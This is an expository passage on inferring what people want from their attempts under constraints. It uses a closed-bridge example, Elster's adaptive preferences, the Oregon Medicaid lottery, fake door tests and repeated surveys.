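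In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster considers people whose wants do change. The title comes from the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls a want adaptive if a process the person neither chose nor noticed has shrunk it to fit what is possible. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, and from learning through experience that something is not worth having. He notes that the fox, strictly speaking, has changed its belief about the grapes and may like sweet ones as much as ever.

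Suppose the bridge reopens and a resident thinks there is an even chance of finding the market open. The expected value of the trip must be more than 2 to justify the effort. If the market is still worth 10 to them, the expected value is 5, so they go. If its value has shrunk to 3, the expected value is only 1.5, so they stay home. Reopening the bridge can therefore show whether a want was suppressed or lost, but only if a lost want doesn't come back. Elster suggests that it often will, because wants that adapted to a lack of options tend to reverse when the options return, while wants based on experience of both alternatives tend to last. So a resident who crosses on the first day may have wanted to go all along, or may have started wanting to again.

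Experiments that measure wants at more than one time can separate these possibilities. In *Greener Grass or Sour Grapes?* (2020), Sjåstad, Baumeister and Ent gave people false scores on a practice test. Those who believed they had done badly expected less happiness from a top score on the real test than the others did. When people then received a top score, both groups were about equally happy. A learner that asked them what they wanted just after the practice test would have received a sincere but misleading answer, because failure had lowered their estimate of how much they would enjoy success.

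*Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) found that San Franciscans viewed a ban on selling plastic water bottles more favourably shortly after it took effect than shortly before. The timing suggests that people begin to accept a restriction when it takes effect, before they have much experience of living with it, although attitudes to a ban are not the same as a desire for bottled water.

### Attempts that don't reflect a want

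The model of trying can also mislead in the other direction, because an attempt that takes almost no effort is only weak evidence of a want. Suppose clicking a button to hear when a product is back in stock takes effort equal to 0.01 units of value and has an even chance of success. The click then shows only that the person values the product at more than 0.02.

People may also benefit from the attempt itself. If that benefit is $b$, they try when

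$$pV + b > c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V > \frac{c-b}{p}$$

If trying has a downside of 2 and a benefit of 3 regardless of the outcome, someone will try even if success is worth nothing to them. Unemployed people may have to apply for jobs to keep their benefits, and employees may pursue a project because a manager told them to. In the American survey, people outside the labour force are asked whether they want a job, but under the main questions, people who have applied for one count as unemployed whatever their reason for applying.

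An observer who knows about an outside incentive can account for it when inferring what a person wants. Without that knowledge, seeing repeated attempts doesn't help, because someone under orders will try as often as someone who cares about the goal. The observer learns more from whether the person keeps trying after the pressure ends or puts in more effort than the order requires.

An attempt may also end for reasons unrelated to the obstacle. Suppose that when the bridge is open, 10 of every 100 people who reach the last corner turn back there, perhaps because they remember that they already have food. When a notice at that corner announces that the bridge is closed, all 100 turn back, though about 10 would have done so anyway. An observer can subtract about 10 from the total but can't tell which people had changed their minds. Infants could tell an adult who was unable to hand over a toy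 from one who was unwilling, but those adults moved differently, whereas the people at the corner may all stop and turn round in the same way.

### What each remedy can identify

Lifting the constraint is the most direct test, but other things may change at the same time. A lottery solves this problem by choosing at random whose constraint is lifted. In 2008, Oregon drew names from a waiting list of about 90,000 people for the chance to apply for Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. In *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* (2012), Finkelstein, Taubman and colleagues used the draw to estimate the effect of having insurance. After about a year, insurance had made people 35% more likely to have an outpatient visit and 15% more likely to take prescription drugs.

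The draw was random, so differences in health or motivation can't explain the result. It shows that cost or lack of access had kept people from care they would otherwise have used. It doesn't show how much they wanted this care, since insurance made it much cheaper and doctors influence what patients use. Everyone in the lottery had joined the waiting list, so the study leaves out people who wanted insurance but thought it pointless to sign up.

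Behavior just after a constraint ends can be misleading too. Some residents may cross the bridge out of curiosity or to make purchases they had put off, and others may stay away because they haven't heard that it is open. The number of crossings some months later is a better guide to a lasting want, although by then adaptive wants may have had time to recover.

Another remedy is to watch people who don't know about the constraint. Their attempts show what they would do if it were absent, but they may not be typical. Suppose half of 100 residents badly want to reach the market. These 50 cross often, so 80% of them have heard about the closure, compared with 20% of the others. Of the 50 residents who haven't heard, only 10 badly want to reach the market, so an observer who relied on this group would estimate the share who do at 20% instead of 50%. Observing during the first hours of an unannounced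 closure avoids the problem, because nobody knows about it yet.

In "fake door" tests, companies advertise a product, deliberately hide that it doesn't exist, and count how many people try to buy it. This can reveal demand for something nobody has ever been able to obtain, which sales records can't. Clicking takes very little effort, so a test that takes people as far as the payment page gives a higher lower bound on how much they want the product. It also wastes their time and deceives them.

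Of these remedies, only direct questions can reveal the wants of people who know about a constraint and have never tried to overcome it. The job survey shows that answers can predict behaviour, but people tend to overstate their wants when a question is hypothetical. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) covers 28 studies that compared what people said they would pay with what they actually paid, and the median ratio of stated to actual payments was 1.35. A question is more informative when it mentions the money and effort involved, since "Do you want to go to the market?" leaves each resident to imagine a different price and a different walk.

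Asking the same people before, during and after a constraint can separate explanations that asking once can't. Suppose residents rate from 0 to 10 how much they want to visit the market.

| Before the closure | During | After reopening | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 9 | They stopped trying but still wanted to go |
| 9 | 4 | 9 | The want adapted to the closure, then returned |
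| 9 | 4 | 4 | The want changed for good, perhaps because they came to prefer the shop |

A comparison group whose bridge stayed open would show whether ratings were falling anyway. The design still needs a rating from before the bridge closed, which doesn't exist for someone who grew up with it closed. They may also have no clear idea of what the market would be like. Asking them again after a few visits would show whether they like it now, but not whether they wanted it before.
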